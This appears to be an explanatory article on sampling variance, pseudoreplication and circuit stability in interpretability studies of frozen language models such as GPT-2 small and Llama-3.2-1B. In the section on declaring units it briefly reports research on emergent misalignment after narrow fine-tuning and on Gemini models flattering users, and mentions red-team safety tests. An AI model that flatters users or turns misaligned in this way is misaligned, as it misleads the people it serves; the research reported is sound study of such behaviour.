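# Replication and variance in interpretability research on a single frozen model

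## What can still vary when the weights are fixed

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. Barez, Wu and colleagues observe in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), that most of this work treats a trained network as static. Researchers run experiments on one frozen model, whose weights no longer change. These experiments repeat almost perfectly because the same input and weights give the same output, apart from tiny rounding differences. The conclusions are less secure because they can also depend on which sentences the researchers test, how they switch off part of the network and, often, which second model they train as a measuring tool.

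### Inside GPT-2 small

A language model takes in a text prompt split into tokens (words or parts of words) and returns a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A higher logit means a higher probability. The model computes the logits through many layers of arithmetic. The weights are the constants in that arithmetic, which are set during training and stay the same for every prompt. The activations are the intermediate results, and they vary with the prompt.

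Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the residual stream, and every component reads from this stream and adds its own output back in. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's. MLP blocks (multilayer perceptrons) transform the numbers at each position separately. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, Barez and colleagues write the stream after layer ℓ as a plain sum:

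h_ℓ = h_0 + (attention outputs of layers 1 to ℓ) + (MLP outputs of layers 1 to ℓ)

where h_0 is the numerical encoding of the input tokens. The sum is what makes experiments practical. A researcher can swap out one term, let the later layers recompute as usual, and see how the final logits respond.

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how the model completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. They generated their prompts with a program that filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong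 one. Across 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, a gap that makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later study of the same model on the same task, gives an accuracy of 79.7%. It is easier for the correct name to score higher than one other name than to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, and this may explain much of the gap. So even a figure for the model's outward behaviour means little unless the reader knows how it was scored.

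### The experimental tools

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one that the same component produced on a different prompt. For the Mary sentence, the researcher runs the model on a counterfactual input, such as a sentence with three unrelated names and so no single right answer, and stores the output of one attention head. The researcher then runs the Mary sentence twice, once unchanged and once with the stored output in place of the head's own, and compares the two logit differences. A large fall suggests that the head carried information the answer depends on. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the reverse swap, which uses a clean run, a corrupted run, and a corrupted run in which one component gets its clean activation back. The researcher then looks for a recovery in performance instead of a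 loss.

Ablation overwrites the activation with a baseline value, such as zero or the component's average over many prompts, to see what the model loses. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each template. A head ablated this way still supplies information about the grammar of the sentence, but no longer about the identities of the people in it.

A circuit is a small set of components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others turn attention away from "John", and a group called name mover heads copies the remaining name to the output. The circuit is faithful to the extent that it reproduces the full model's behaviour when researchers ablate the rest of the network. Wang and colleagues ablated only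 the other attention heads and left the MLP blocks running.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the prompt from the activations, such as whether the first or second name is the right answer. Accurate predictions show that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. A steering vector is a direction added to the activations to push the output one way. Researchers often compute it by taking the average activation on one set of prompts (for example, those where the first name is the answer) and subtracting the average on another set (those where the second name is).

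A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Researchers hope each entry will correspond to one recognisable concept, such as "this name has appeared before". Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps most entries' coefficients at zero.

### One prompt pair gives one number

Patching has a simple formula. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define the effect of a component e as

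S(e, x, x_corr) = Y(x, M_e(x_corr)) − Y(x, M_e(x))

Here x is the clean prompt, x_corr is the counterfactual input, and M_e(x) and M_e(x_corr) are the activations of component e on them. Y is the output measure, such as the logit difference, for a run on x with the component's activation set to the given value. S is therefore the output measure with the component patched minus the measure without patching. The original formula takes an expectation of each term, which is unnecessary for a model that gives one definite output per run.

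In an invented example, the logit difference is 3.5 on the untouched Mary sentence and 2.3 with one head patched. Then S = 2.3 − 3.5 = −1.2, and the minus sign means the head was helping. Barez and colleagues subtract in the opposite order and would report +1.2, so anyone comparing two papers has to check the sign convention first.

Once the researcher has chosen the component, the two prompts and the output measure, nothing in this expression is random. Every run gives −1.2, up to rounding, so one run is enough for a claim about this pair of prompts alone.

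### A claim about a behaviour concerns an average

Few papers stop at one pair of sentences. The claim that a head moves names in indirect object identification covers every sentence of that type, or at least every sentence that the 15 templates can generate. Méloux and colleagues express the target of such a claim as the average of S over a distribution D of prompt pairs:

μ_e = E[S(e, x, x_corr)], with (x, x_corr) drawn from D

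Nobody can run the whole distribution, so the researcher draws n pairs and estimates μ_e with the mean of their scores. Suppose five pairs give −1.2, −0.4, −0.9, −0.1 and −1.4. Their mean is −0.8 and their standard deviation is 0.54. If the five are independent draws, the standard error of the mean is 0.54/√5, or about 0.24. Another five pairs would give a somewhat different mean, even though all ten scores are exact.

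The scores range from −0.1 to −1.4 because this head matters more in some sentences than in others, not because of measurement error. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the mean but does not reduce the spread. The mean can also obscure these differences, since a head that scores −1.6 on half the sentences and zero on the rest has the same mean as one that scores −0.8 on all of them.

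To turn average effects into a circuit, the researcher applies a selection rule, such as keeping every connection whose average effect exceeds a threshold. A small change in the sample can then add or remove a connection whose average effect is close to the threshold. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, use a different rule. They first extract a separate circuit for each prompt, then define the circuit for the task as the components that appear in at least a given share of those circuits, such as half. A published circuit therefore depends on the model, the sample of prompts and the selection rule.

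### Three reasons why two studies can disagree

Two teams can study the same frozen model on the same task and publish different circuits. One possible reason is sampling variance. Each team drew its own prompts, so their averages differ by chance. This part of the disagreement shrinks as the samples grow. With independent draws, quadrupling the number of prompts halves the standard error.

Another source of variance is method sensitivity. One team may have ablated with zeros and the other with averages, or one may have computed every patching effect exactly while the other used a faster gradient-based approximation. Both choices are defensible. Using more prompts does not remove the difference, because each procedure converges to its own value. Some choices, such as the gradient approximation, affect only how well a study estimates a quantity on which both teams agree. Others change the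 quantity. Ablating with zeros measures a head's effect relative to zero, while ablating with averages measures its effect relative to its own average, so neither result is a poor estimate of the other. Méloux and colleagues similarly point out that a researcher who changes the strength of the random noise used to corrupt a prompt also changes the question.

The teams may also face non-identifiability, which means that several explanations fit equally well even with unlimited data. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows this in networks that had learned simple logical functions and were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. Multiple circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and some had more than one valid interpretation. Several algorithms matched the causal structure of one network, and a single algorithm could match different parts of it.

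No such complete search is possible in a language model, so it is uncertain how far the result carries over. One reason to take it seriously is that Wang and colleagues found backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small, which take over copying the name only after a researcher ablates the regular ones. Given this redundancy, more than one set of heads may be able to perform the same task.

Méloux and colleagues warn that unstable circuits do not prove non-identifiability, since small samples and rough approximations also produce instability. A procedure that returns the same circuit every time does not show that the circuit is unique, because it may always break ties in the same way among many circuits that fit equally well. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation needs to be unique at all. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* raises the option of requiring only that an explanation predict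 the model's behaviour or allow someone to control it. By that standard, two different circuits could both be acceptable, and a second team's result would not count against the first.

### Where the variation comes from

The possible sources run from the choice of prompts, which a researcher can change in seconds, to the choice of model.

| Source | What changes |
|---|---|
| Dataset draw | Which prompts, out of all that the same generator could produce, enter the average |
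| Wording | The sentence around the same names and the same meaning |
| Baseline and method | The replacement activation, the output measure, the scoring formula or the rule for selecting a circuit |
| Arithmetic | The rounding inside each run, and with it the last digits of the result |
| Seed of a trained tool | The random starting point and data order of a probe or sparse autoencoder |
| Training run | The random initialisation and data order of the model itself, and so all its weights |
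| Model family | The architecture, the size and the training data, along with the weights |

Everything else in a study can vary while the model stays frozen, down to the random seed used to train an interpretability tool. A new training run or model family brings new weights, so work on a single frozen model cannot measure how much results depend on either.

### Reproduction and replication

Whether a second study confirms a first depends on which of these things it changed. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) distinguishes reproducibility from replicability by whether the second study uses new data. A result is reproducible if the same data, code, methods and conditions of analysis give consistent results again, and replicable if studies of the same scientific question, each with its own data, reach consistent results. The same investigators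 can carry out a replication in the same laboratory. The National Academies write that one can in many cases expect a reproduction to match the original almost bit for bit, while the outcome of a replication may be a matter of degree.

Someone who runs Wang and colleagues' code on GPT-2 small with the original prompts is trying to reproduce their results. Someone who measures the same heads on newly generated sentences is trying to replicate those results with new data but the same weights. Looking for the same mechanism in another model is closer to testing what the National Academies call generalizability, which is whether results apply to contexts or populations that differ from the original ones.

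Not everyone uses the words this way. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, found different groups using them "in utter contradiction with each other". Some fields treat the two as synonyms, some follow the National Academies' usage, and some reverse it. In 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery, a computer science society, chose the reversed usage for the badges it attaches to articles, with "replicability" meaning reuse of the original author's code and data and "reproducibility" meaning building everything afresh. Many interpretability researchers come from computer science, so a paper that reports a successful replication may mean only that someone reran the original code.

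The difference matters most when reruns take little compute. Suppose a researcher runs the Mary sentence and its counterfactual a thousand times and gets −1.2 every time. The scores have a standard deviation of zero, so the usual formula with n = 1,000 gives a standard error of zero, as if the head's average effect were known exactly. Yet the average over the five invented pairs was −0.8, and one of them gave only −0.1. Counting the reruns as separate evidence is pseudoreplication. For a claim about indirect object identification, the thousand runs are a sample of n = 1, which is too small to estimate the spread across sentence pairs.

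## Stating the claim and choosing the unit to count

The researcher has to decide first what the claim covers, because that determines whether a thousand runs are a large sample or a sample of one.

### What the claim covers

Suppose a researcher ablates one head of GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts and finds that the logit difference falls by 0.10 on average. The prompts come from ten templates, each filled with 100 different sets of names. The researcher could state this result as any of several claims, each with a different sample size.

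| What the claim covers | Unit of inference | Units in this study |
|---|---|---|
| These 1,000 prompts | None needed, because the researcher has run them all | Complete |
| Any sentence the ten templates can produce | Prompt | 1,000 |
| The task in any wording | Template | 10 |
| Everything this model does with names | Task | 1 |
| Models of the same kind | Trained model | 1 |

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, uses an older distinction between idiographic research, which describes an individual case, and nomothetic research, which draws general conclusions about a population. Trott considers mechanistic interpretability arguably nomothetic in its aims, but in practice researchers study particular model instances, each with its own architecture, initial parameters and training data.

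A list of head numbers may be enough for someone who only wants to map GPT-2 small. The list does not carry over to a second model, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Even if the two models share an architecture and training data, there is no reason to expect the third head of a layer to do the same job in both. A general claim has to describe the head by something another model could share, such as its function.

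A study can be idiographic about models and nomothetic about sentences. Work on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, for example, examines one network but surveys many sentences. A better sample of sentences strengthens conclusions about how GPT-2 small handles the task, but not conclusions about other networks. The population is also harder to define for models. A researcher can write a program that generates sentences and treat its output as the population, but Trott finds no clear principle for what a representative sample of language models would be.

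Claims also differ in their level of detail. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that the field still lacks a general logic for inferring mechanisms from experimental results. One of their principles is to look for what stays the same as conditions change, since the algorithm may persist even if the components that carry it out change. The claim "these three heads copy the name" can therefore fail on new sentences even if "some group of heads copies the name" still holds.

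Narrowing a claim need not make a paper less useful. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) includes a checklist of common errors, including claiming generality from a single distribution of inputs. According to that work, a paper that states its limits is more valuable than one whose wording implies stronger evidence than it reports, even if the careful paper claims less.

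### Pseudoreplication and the fixed-effect fallacy

The term pseudoreplication comes from ecology. *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) describes a hypothetical test of whether maple leaves decompose at different rates at depths of one metre and ten metres in a lake. The ecologist puts eight bags of leaves at a single location at each depth, collects them a month later and finds a statistically significant difference. This is evidence that the two locations differ, but it doesn't show that depth is the reason, because two locations at the same depth might have differed just as much. The units to count are the locations, and the eight bags at each one are repeated measurements of a single unit.

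Hurlbert defines pseudoreplication as testing for an effect with "an error term inappropriate to the hypothesis being considered". The fault is in the combination of data, analysis and claim. Eight bags at one spot are a reasonable way to measure decomposition at that spot. Hurlbert reviewed 176 experimental studies published since 1960 and found pseudoreplication in 27% of them, and in 48% of those that used inferential statistics.

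Prompts from one template tend to give similar results. If ablating the head has little effect on a sentence about Mary and John that ends "gave a drink to", it will probably have little effect when the names are Anna and Peter. Testing a hundred sets of names shows how much the effect varies with the names, but not with the sentence around them. The same problem arises when a researcher samples several generations (pieces of text the model writes) from one prompt, since they all share its topic and difficulty.

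Psychologists ran into this problem in experiments with words. Herbert Clark's 1973 paper *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* argued that words and sentences have idiosyncrasies, as participants do, and that an analysis has to account for both sources of variation. Stimuli are fixed effects if they are the only ones of interest, and random effects if they represent a larger population. The fallacy is to analyse stimuli as fixed and then draw a conclusion about the larger population.

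Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, compare two possible titles for one brain-imaging paper. In the first, a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the second, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would prefer the second title, but it needs an analysis that treats the six words as a sample of nouns and verbs. When Westfall and colleagues reanalysed several imaging datasets with stimuli as a random effect, they found that the standard analysis had inflated the test statistics by 50% to 200% in most of the datasets.

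In their simulations, the inflation grew with the number of participants and shrank with the number of stimuli. Similarly, when a researcher draws more generations from the same few prompts, the interval narrows around the average for those prompts, which may differ from the average for the task. *The generalizability crisis* extends the argument beyond stimuli to tasks and research sites, which psychologists also generalise over without treating as random.

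Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, separates three things that can all be called n. The unit of observation is a single response. The experimental unit is the smallest thing the researcher sampled or manipulated independently, and the unit of analysis is the level at which the researcher draws the conclusion. The experimental unit is the model in a comparison of several models and the prompt condition in a study that varies the prompt within one model.

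### Declaring a unit for every measurement

Emergent misalignment is a model's tendency to behave badly on unrelated questions after further training on a narrow dataset of bad advice or insecure code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied it in one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and stated the unit of inference for each measurement. The usual unit is the prompt cluster, which is one distinct prompt with its paraphrases and every generation drawn from it. Nadaf averages within each cluster, then analyses the averages.

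| Measurement | Rows of data | Distinct prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Free answers in the experiment on the first training step | 5,200 | 8 |
| Answers after interventions on the model's activations | 2,100 | 83 |
| Answers after training on one or more domains, per trained model | 670 | 52 |
| Preference for misaligned answers at the first training step | 195 | 75 |

For the measurement with 670 rows, Nadaf had kept each trained model's overall rate of misaligned answers but not the judgement on each answer, and so could not average by prompt. The paper instead gives the rate over all 670 answers, with an interval calculated as if there were only 52, one per prompt. For a model trained on bad data from four domains, the rate is 26.9% and the interval runs from 16.7% to 40.2%. The same formula with n = 670 would give about 23.7% to 30.4%. The wider interval is deliberately cautious, since the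 calculation treats the roughly 13 answers to each prompt as no more informative than one.

Nadaf also reports exceptions to the rule. One group of tests counted all 195 rows as units, although the rows came from only 75 prompts. At the row level, one test in this group seemed to rule out any effect larger than 0.4 standard deviations. Counting by prompt widens the interval, so Nadaf concludes only that the test found no effect.

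The choice of unit can change the estimate as well as the interval. For one set of 700 generations, Nadaf gets a misalignment rate of 45.4% by averaging within each prompt first and 50.4% by pooling the answers, with the same exclusions. Pooling gives more weight to prompts with more usable answers, so the two methods agree only when every prompt contributes the same number.

Other work shows why one unit may not suit every claim. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies misalignment that arises from examples in the prompt, uses two-way clusters for its main replication, question clusters for its auxiliary experiments and purely descriptive intervals for individual completions. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses a safety test that sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and flagged 4 prompts. The rate per prompt has a 95% interval of 0.33%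 to 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, but readers cannot calculate the rate per response because the developer did not publish how many of the 1,640 responses were at fault.

When the individual results are available, a researcher can find the interval with a cluster bootstrap. The researcher draws whole prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the rows for each, recalculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. Resampling single rows would treat rows from the same prompt as independent. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole clusters for the same reason.

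### Separating the model from the templates

A variance-components model splits each measured effect into parts:

y_mtp = μ + a_m + b_t + e_mtp

Here y_mtp is the effect measured in model m with prompt p from template t. The mean μ is the average effect over all models and templates in the population. The model term a_m is model m's departure from that average, the template term b_t is template t's departure from it, and e_mtp is what remains for the individual prompt. Each of the last three terms averages zero over its population and has its own standard deviation.

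*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) fitted a statistical model of this type to text from 12 language models. Each language model was given 10 prompts asking for uses of a plastic bottle and responded 100 times to each. Differences between models accounted for 41% of the variance in originality, and differences between prompts for 36%. Another 12% came from prompts that worked better for some models than for others, and 11% from variation between repeated responses. For the number of ideas, differences between models accounted for 51% of the variance and differences between prompts for only 4%.

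These percentages describe creative writing and need not apply to the effect of a head, but they show that the model term can be the largest of all. Haase and colleagues could estimate it because they had 12 models. In a study of one frozen model, the same value a_1 is part of every measurement:

y_1tp = (μ + a_1) + b_t + e_1tp

The average over prompts therefore estimates only the sum μ + a_1. An average of 0.10 could mean that the effect is 0.10 in models generally and this model is typical, or that the effect is 0.50 in models generally and this model falls 0.40 short. The data would be the same in both cases on every prompt, so adding prompts cannot distinguish them.

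The formula for the uncertainty leads to the same conclusion. With T templates and P prompts in each, the squared standard error of the average, taken as an estimate of μ, is

σ²_model + σ²_template/T + σ²_prompt/(T × P)

More templates shrink the second and third terms, and more prompts per template shrink the third. Neither affects σ²_model, and one model gives no estimate of it because a single value has no measurable spread. A study of one model therefore cannot produce an interval for other models, however many prompts it uses. Nadaf makes a similar point about the bootstrap, which shows how a result might change with other prompts but not with another training run. Lin advises treating results from fewer than about five models as essentially descriptive of those models.

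Data from one model also cannot show whether a template is unusual in general or only for this model. That does not matter for a claim about this model, where the quantity to estimate is μ + a_1.

### A worked example with ten templates

Suppose, using invented values, that the 1,000 prompts have an average effect of 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between templates and 0.3 between prompts within a template. The total variance is 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13. A researcher who treats all 1,000 prompts as independent gets a standard error of √(0.13/1000), or about 0.011, and a 95% interval of about ±0.02. The effect then appears to lie between 0.08 and 0.12, far from zero.

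For a claim about the task in any wording, the standard error is

√(0.04/10 + 0.09/1000) = √0.00409 ≈ 0.064

Ten templates leave nine degrees of freedom, so the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.26 instead of the usual 1.96. The interval is about 0.10 ± 0.14, or −0.04 to 0.24. This includes zero, so the data no longer show that the head helps on average. If the template effects are normally distributed, the naive interval contains the true average only about 27% of the time.

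To calculate the standard error correctly, the researcher averages the results for the 100 prompts in each template, takes the standard deviation of the ten averages and divides it by √10. Lin notes that this is equivalent to fitting a multilevel model when the clusters are of equal size. Cluster-robust standard errors, another common remedy, are less reliable here because they tend to be too small when there are few clusters. Lin gives roughly 20 clusters as a common threshold, while *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a minimum of about 50.

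The design effect expresses the loss of information as a single number:

DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variance that lies between templates. In the example ρ = 0.04/0.13, or about 0.31, so DEFF is about 31. Dividing 1,000 by the design effect gives an effective sample size of about 32. The 1,000 prompts are worth about 32 independent ones.

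Even a low correlation within clusters matters when the clusters are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates that with ρ = 0.1 and 25 prompts per cluster, the effective sample is about 29% of the nominal one. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of how readily Google's Gemini models tell users what they want to hear, measured this loss in its own data. Its 8,830 responses to 350 prompts had an intraclass correlation of 0.171 and a design effect of 5.15, making them equivalent to about 1,716 independent responses. The reported intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow, although every main effect kept the same direction in a reanalysis by prompt. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found clustered standard errors more than three times the naive ones in some language-model evaluations, and recommends publishing the number of clusters beside the number of questions.

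How the researcher spends extra effort makes a large difference:

| Templates × prompts per template | Total prompts | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 100 | 1,000 | 0.0640 | ±0.14 |
| 10 × 200 | 2,000 | 0.0636 | ±0.14 |
| 20 × 50 | 1,000 | 0.0457 | ±0.10 |
| 50 × 20 | 1,000 | 0.0298 | ±0.06 |
| 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 | 0.0114 | ±0.02 |

Doubling the prompts in each template hardly helps, because with only ten templates the standard error cannot fall below 0.2/√10, or about 0.063. Spreading the original 1,000 prompts over 20 templates reduces the standard error to about 0.046 without any extra model runs. The naive calculation becomes correct when every prompt has its own template.

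It is also nearly correct for a narrower claim. If the researcher wants the average over only these ten templates, the template terms are constants and only the choice of names is random. The standard error is then √(0.09/1000), or about 0.0095, which again gives about ±0.02. A paper could correctly report both 0.10 ± 0.02 for sentences from the ten templates and 0.10 ± 0.14 for the task in any wording.

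### Whether a deterministic model needs statistics

Someone might object that none of this applies to a deterministic model. On this view, the head's effect on each prompt is exact, so the average is exact too and needs no error bar.

A claim about a finite list of prompts needs no interval if the researcher has run them all. For example, a researcher can run all 8,100 ordered sums of two two-digit numbers in a fixed format and report a head's average effect over them without an interval. Westfall and colleagues make the same exception for experiments whose stimuli include the whole population of interest.

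When a researcher runs a random sample of n prompts from a finite list of N, the usual standard error for independent draws is multiplied by about √(1 − n/N). Running 900 of 1,000 prompts cuts it to about a third, and running all of them cuts it to zero.

The objection fails when the claim also covers prompts that nobody has run, because the average then depends on which prompts the researcher happened to draw. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* treats test questions this way, as draws from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions.

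Making a model's answers deterministic can increase the spread of scores across questions. Suppose a model with random sampling answers half the questions correctly 60% of the time and the other half 40% of the time. Averaged over many attempts, the scores are 0.6 and 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions. If the model instead always gives its most likely answer, and that answer is right for the first half and wrong for the second, the scores become 1 and 0 and the standard deviation rises to 0.5.

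A better version of the objection is that the super-population is a fiction. A researcher wrote the ten templates rather than drawing them at random from all possible wordings, so they may well resemble one another. The interval of ±0.14 is valid only if new templates would differ from these ten about as much as the ten differ among themselves. If all ten describe someone in a shop giving an object to someone else, the interval is probably too narrow for a claim about the task in any wording.

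This is a good reason to distrust ±0.14 as a statement about all wordings, but it doesn't support ±0.02, which assumes even less variation. The researcher can restrict the claim to the ten templates. Or they can specify a larger set of templates in advance, sample from it at random and make the claim about that set. Other people can then inspect the full set and argue about whether it covers the task.

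## Dataset draws and prompt wording

Once researchers have defined a population of prompts, they can measure how much a circuit depends on the sample drawn from it. They draw a new sample, find the circuit again using the same model, ablation baseline, output measure and selection rule, and compare the two circuits.

### How to resample

If a claim covers any sentence that the chosen templates can produce, the researcher keeps every template and fills it with new names, places and objects. If the claim covers the task in any wording, the researcher resamples whole templates, each with all its prompts. When a program generates the prompts, it can generate new ones. Otherwise the researcher bootstraps the existing prompts or templates, keeping each clean prompt with its counterfactual. A bootstrap sample of ten templates leaves out about 3.5 of them on average, so a component that matters in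 only one template will be missing from many of the new circuits.

Each new sample of prompts has to go through the entire pipeline of scoring, averaging, selection and testing. Retesting the published circuit on new prompts shows whether that circuit still works, but not whether the procedure would have chosen it again. Suppose a published circuit of 20 edges matches the model's answer on 90% of prompts in every new sample, but a fresh search on each sample returns 20 edges, only 8 of which are in the published circuit. The published circuit works on new prompts, but a second team would probably have published a different one.

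Rerunning the pipeline often takes less compute than it seems. Many methods score every component on each prompt and then average the scores, so a researcher can store the per-prompt scores and average resamples of them without running the model again. Only the faithfulness test needs new runs. This shortcut fails when the ablation baseline is an average over the dataset, because a new sample then changes the baseline and therefore every score.

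The researcher compares the structure of the circuits by computing the Jaccard index for each pair and the share of resamples in which each component appears. The researcher should compare faithfulness on prompts that were not used to find the circuits. Li and Subramani, for example, find circuits on 1,000 prompts and test them on 200 others. Méloux and colleagues follow the more common practice of testing each circuit on the dataset used to find it, which tends to overstate the circuit's faithfulness.

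### Circuits from resampled datasets

Méloux and colleagues ran this kind of test on GPT-2 small and on two versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, one of them further trained to follow instructions. The three tasks were indirect object identification, choosing a verb that agrees with a noun ("The workers" needs a plural verb), and completing a range of years with a later year ("The plan lasted from the year 1142 to the year 11"). The resampling results cover every combination of model and task except GPT-2 small on the years task. The bootstrap test used 100 resampled datasets.

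The circuits in this study are sets of edges, the connections that carry the output of one component to the input of a later one. Patching every edge separately is slow, so Méloux and colleagues used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which estimates all the effects together. It scores each edge by multiplying the change in activation between the counterfactual and the clean prompt by the gradient, which is how steeply the output measure responds to that activation. The gradient is averaged over several points between the two prompts. They kept the 30 edges with the largest absolute scores and added more if those did not include a complete path from input to output. Most of the circuits had fewer than 35 edges.

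The scores varied widely across prompts before any selection. When Méloux and colleagues computed the effects of edges in GPT-2 small exactly, the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. It often exceeded the mean when the effects were estimated with the simpler gradient method without integration. Relative to the size of the effect, the approximation therefore adds variation beyond the real differences between prompts.

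Edge selection depends on the order of the average effects. Suppose two edges have true average effects of 1.00 and 1.05, and their scores vary independently across prompts. If each edge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, a sample of 100 prompts puts the edges in the wrong order about 24% of the time. With a standard deviation of 1, this rises to 36%. Reducing the error rate to 5% takes about 540 prompts in the first case and 2,200 in the second.

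Méloux and colleagues ran three tests in which they bootstrapped the dataset, generated new datasets from the same source, or replaced the prompts with paraphrases. They compared the circuits' structure using the mean Jaccard index over pairs of circuits, and measured performance using the circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model make different predictions. They did not paraphrase the verb task, so the table also gives averages over the five combinations that had all three tests.

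| Change to the dataset | Jaccard, all combinations | Jaccard, same five | Circuit error, all | Circuit error, same five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.43 | 0.440 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 | 0.300 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.80 | 0.150 | 0.15 |

On the full averages, circuits from paraphrased prompts seem to make half as many errors as circuits from new datasets, but most of this difference disappears when both are compared on the same five combinations. The gap between the bootstrap and the other two tests remains, and it grows for the Jaccard index.

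The averages also hide large differences between models. On indirect object identification, the mean Jaccard index under the bootstrap was 0.67 for GPT-2 small but 0.39 and 0.34 for the two Llama models. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that stable circuits are harder to find in larger models. The evidence is weak, since the study covers only two model sizes, from different families. GPT-2 small also scored 1.00 on the verb task, where its circuit usually had a single edge. Leaving out that result lowers the bootstrap average from 0.56 to 0.50.

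### Why the bootstrap varied more than new data

Oddly, resampling an existing dataset changed the circuit more than collecting a new one did. A sample of n prompts drawn with replacement from a dataset of n contains about 63% of the original prompts, some of them several times. These duplicates do not explain the result, because in theory they make the average vary by almost exactly as much as it would between new datasets of the same size. Statisticians use the bootstrap for this reason. The way the selection rule turns averages into circuits is less predictable, but all three tests used the same rule.

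Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. This interpretation assumes that all three tests had the same amount of sampling noise, which readers cannot check because the paper does not report the sizes of the datasets or how many prompts they shared. If the generated datasets were larger than the bootstrapped ones, their averages would vary less. Their averages would also vary less if the generator could produce only a few different prompts, as may be true of short ones such as "The workers", because two newly generated datasets would then share many prompts. Paraphrasing may also have kept names and other details constant, which would remove the variation they cause.

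The circuit errors on indirect object identification suggest another difference. For this task, Méloux and colleagues used both an existing dataset and a program that generates new prompts. Their comparison of method settings includes one circuit per model found with the standard settings on a constant dataset, apparently without resampling.

| Model | Error on the constant dataset | Mean error, bootstrap | Mean error, new datasets |
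|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.22 |

The bootstrap hardly changed the error. Most likely, the existing dataset already gave poor circuits and the generated data gave better ones. If so, the two tests differ in their source of prompts as well as in how the researchers resampled them. This weakens Méloux and colleagues' conclusion that the high error under the bootstrap shows a failure to generalise to small changes in the data. The explanation is incomplete, because the bootstrap also gave lower overlap on the years task, where the errors were similar. A cleaner test would draw bootstrap samples and new samples of equal size from one generator.

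Whatever the cause, 0.561 is not a general estimate of how much circuits vary between samples. The result still shows that one dataset of unknown size can be too small to determine a circuit, and that the bootstrap can reveal this when no more prompts are available.

### How much overlap is enough

Méloux and colleagues recommend that papers report the mean Jaccard index and the variation in circuit error under the bootstrap, and they tentatively propose a Jaccard index of 0.8 as the threshold for a stable circuit. Two circuits of equal size reach 0.8 only if they share at least eight-ninths of their edges, so circuits of 20 edges must share at least 18, and circuits with fewer than nine edges must be identical. With their standard settings, they found circuits of seven edges for indirect object identification in both Llama models, and replacing one edge in a circuit of that size lowers the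 index to 0.75.

Large circuits can pass an overlap test partly by chance. Two random sets of 26 attention heads out of the 144 in GPT-2 small have a Jaccard index of about 0.10. If each set contained 130 heads, the index would be about 0.82, enough to pass. A study should therefore report the size of its circuits and the overlap expected from random circuits of that size.

A mean over pairs can also hide a split. If 90 of 100 resamples return one circuit and the other 10 return a circuit that shares no edges with it, the mean Jaccard index is still 0.82. The result passes even though one sample in ten gives a completely different explanation. Méloux and colleagues sometimes found several distinct peaks in the distribution of Jaccard values for GPT-2 small, so this is a practical concern. Plotting all the pairwise values, or listing how often each edge appears, would reveal such a split.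 Méloux and colleagues also note that the index treats all edges as equally important, so a circuit with a stable core and varying peripheral edges may look worse than it is.

A circuit can meet a stability threshold and still match the full model poorly. On the verb task, Llama-3.2-1B circuits found with new datasets had a mean Jaccard index of 0.80 and a mean error of 0.77. The method found mostly the same edges each time, but the circuits disagreed with the full model on about three prompts in four.

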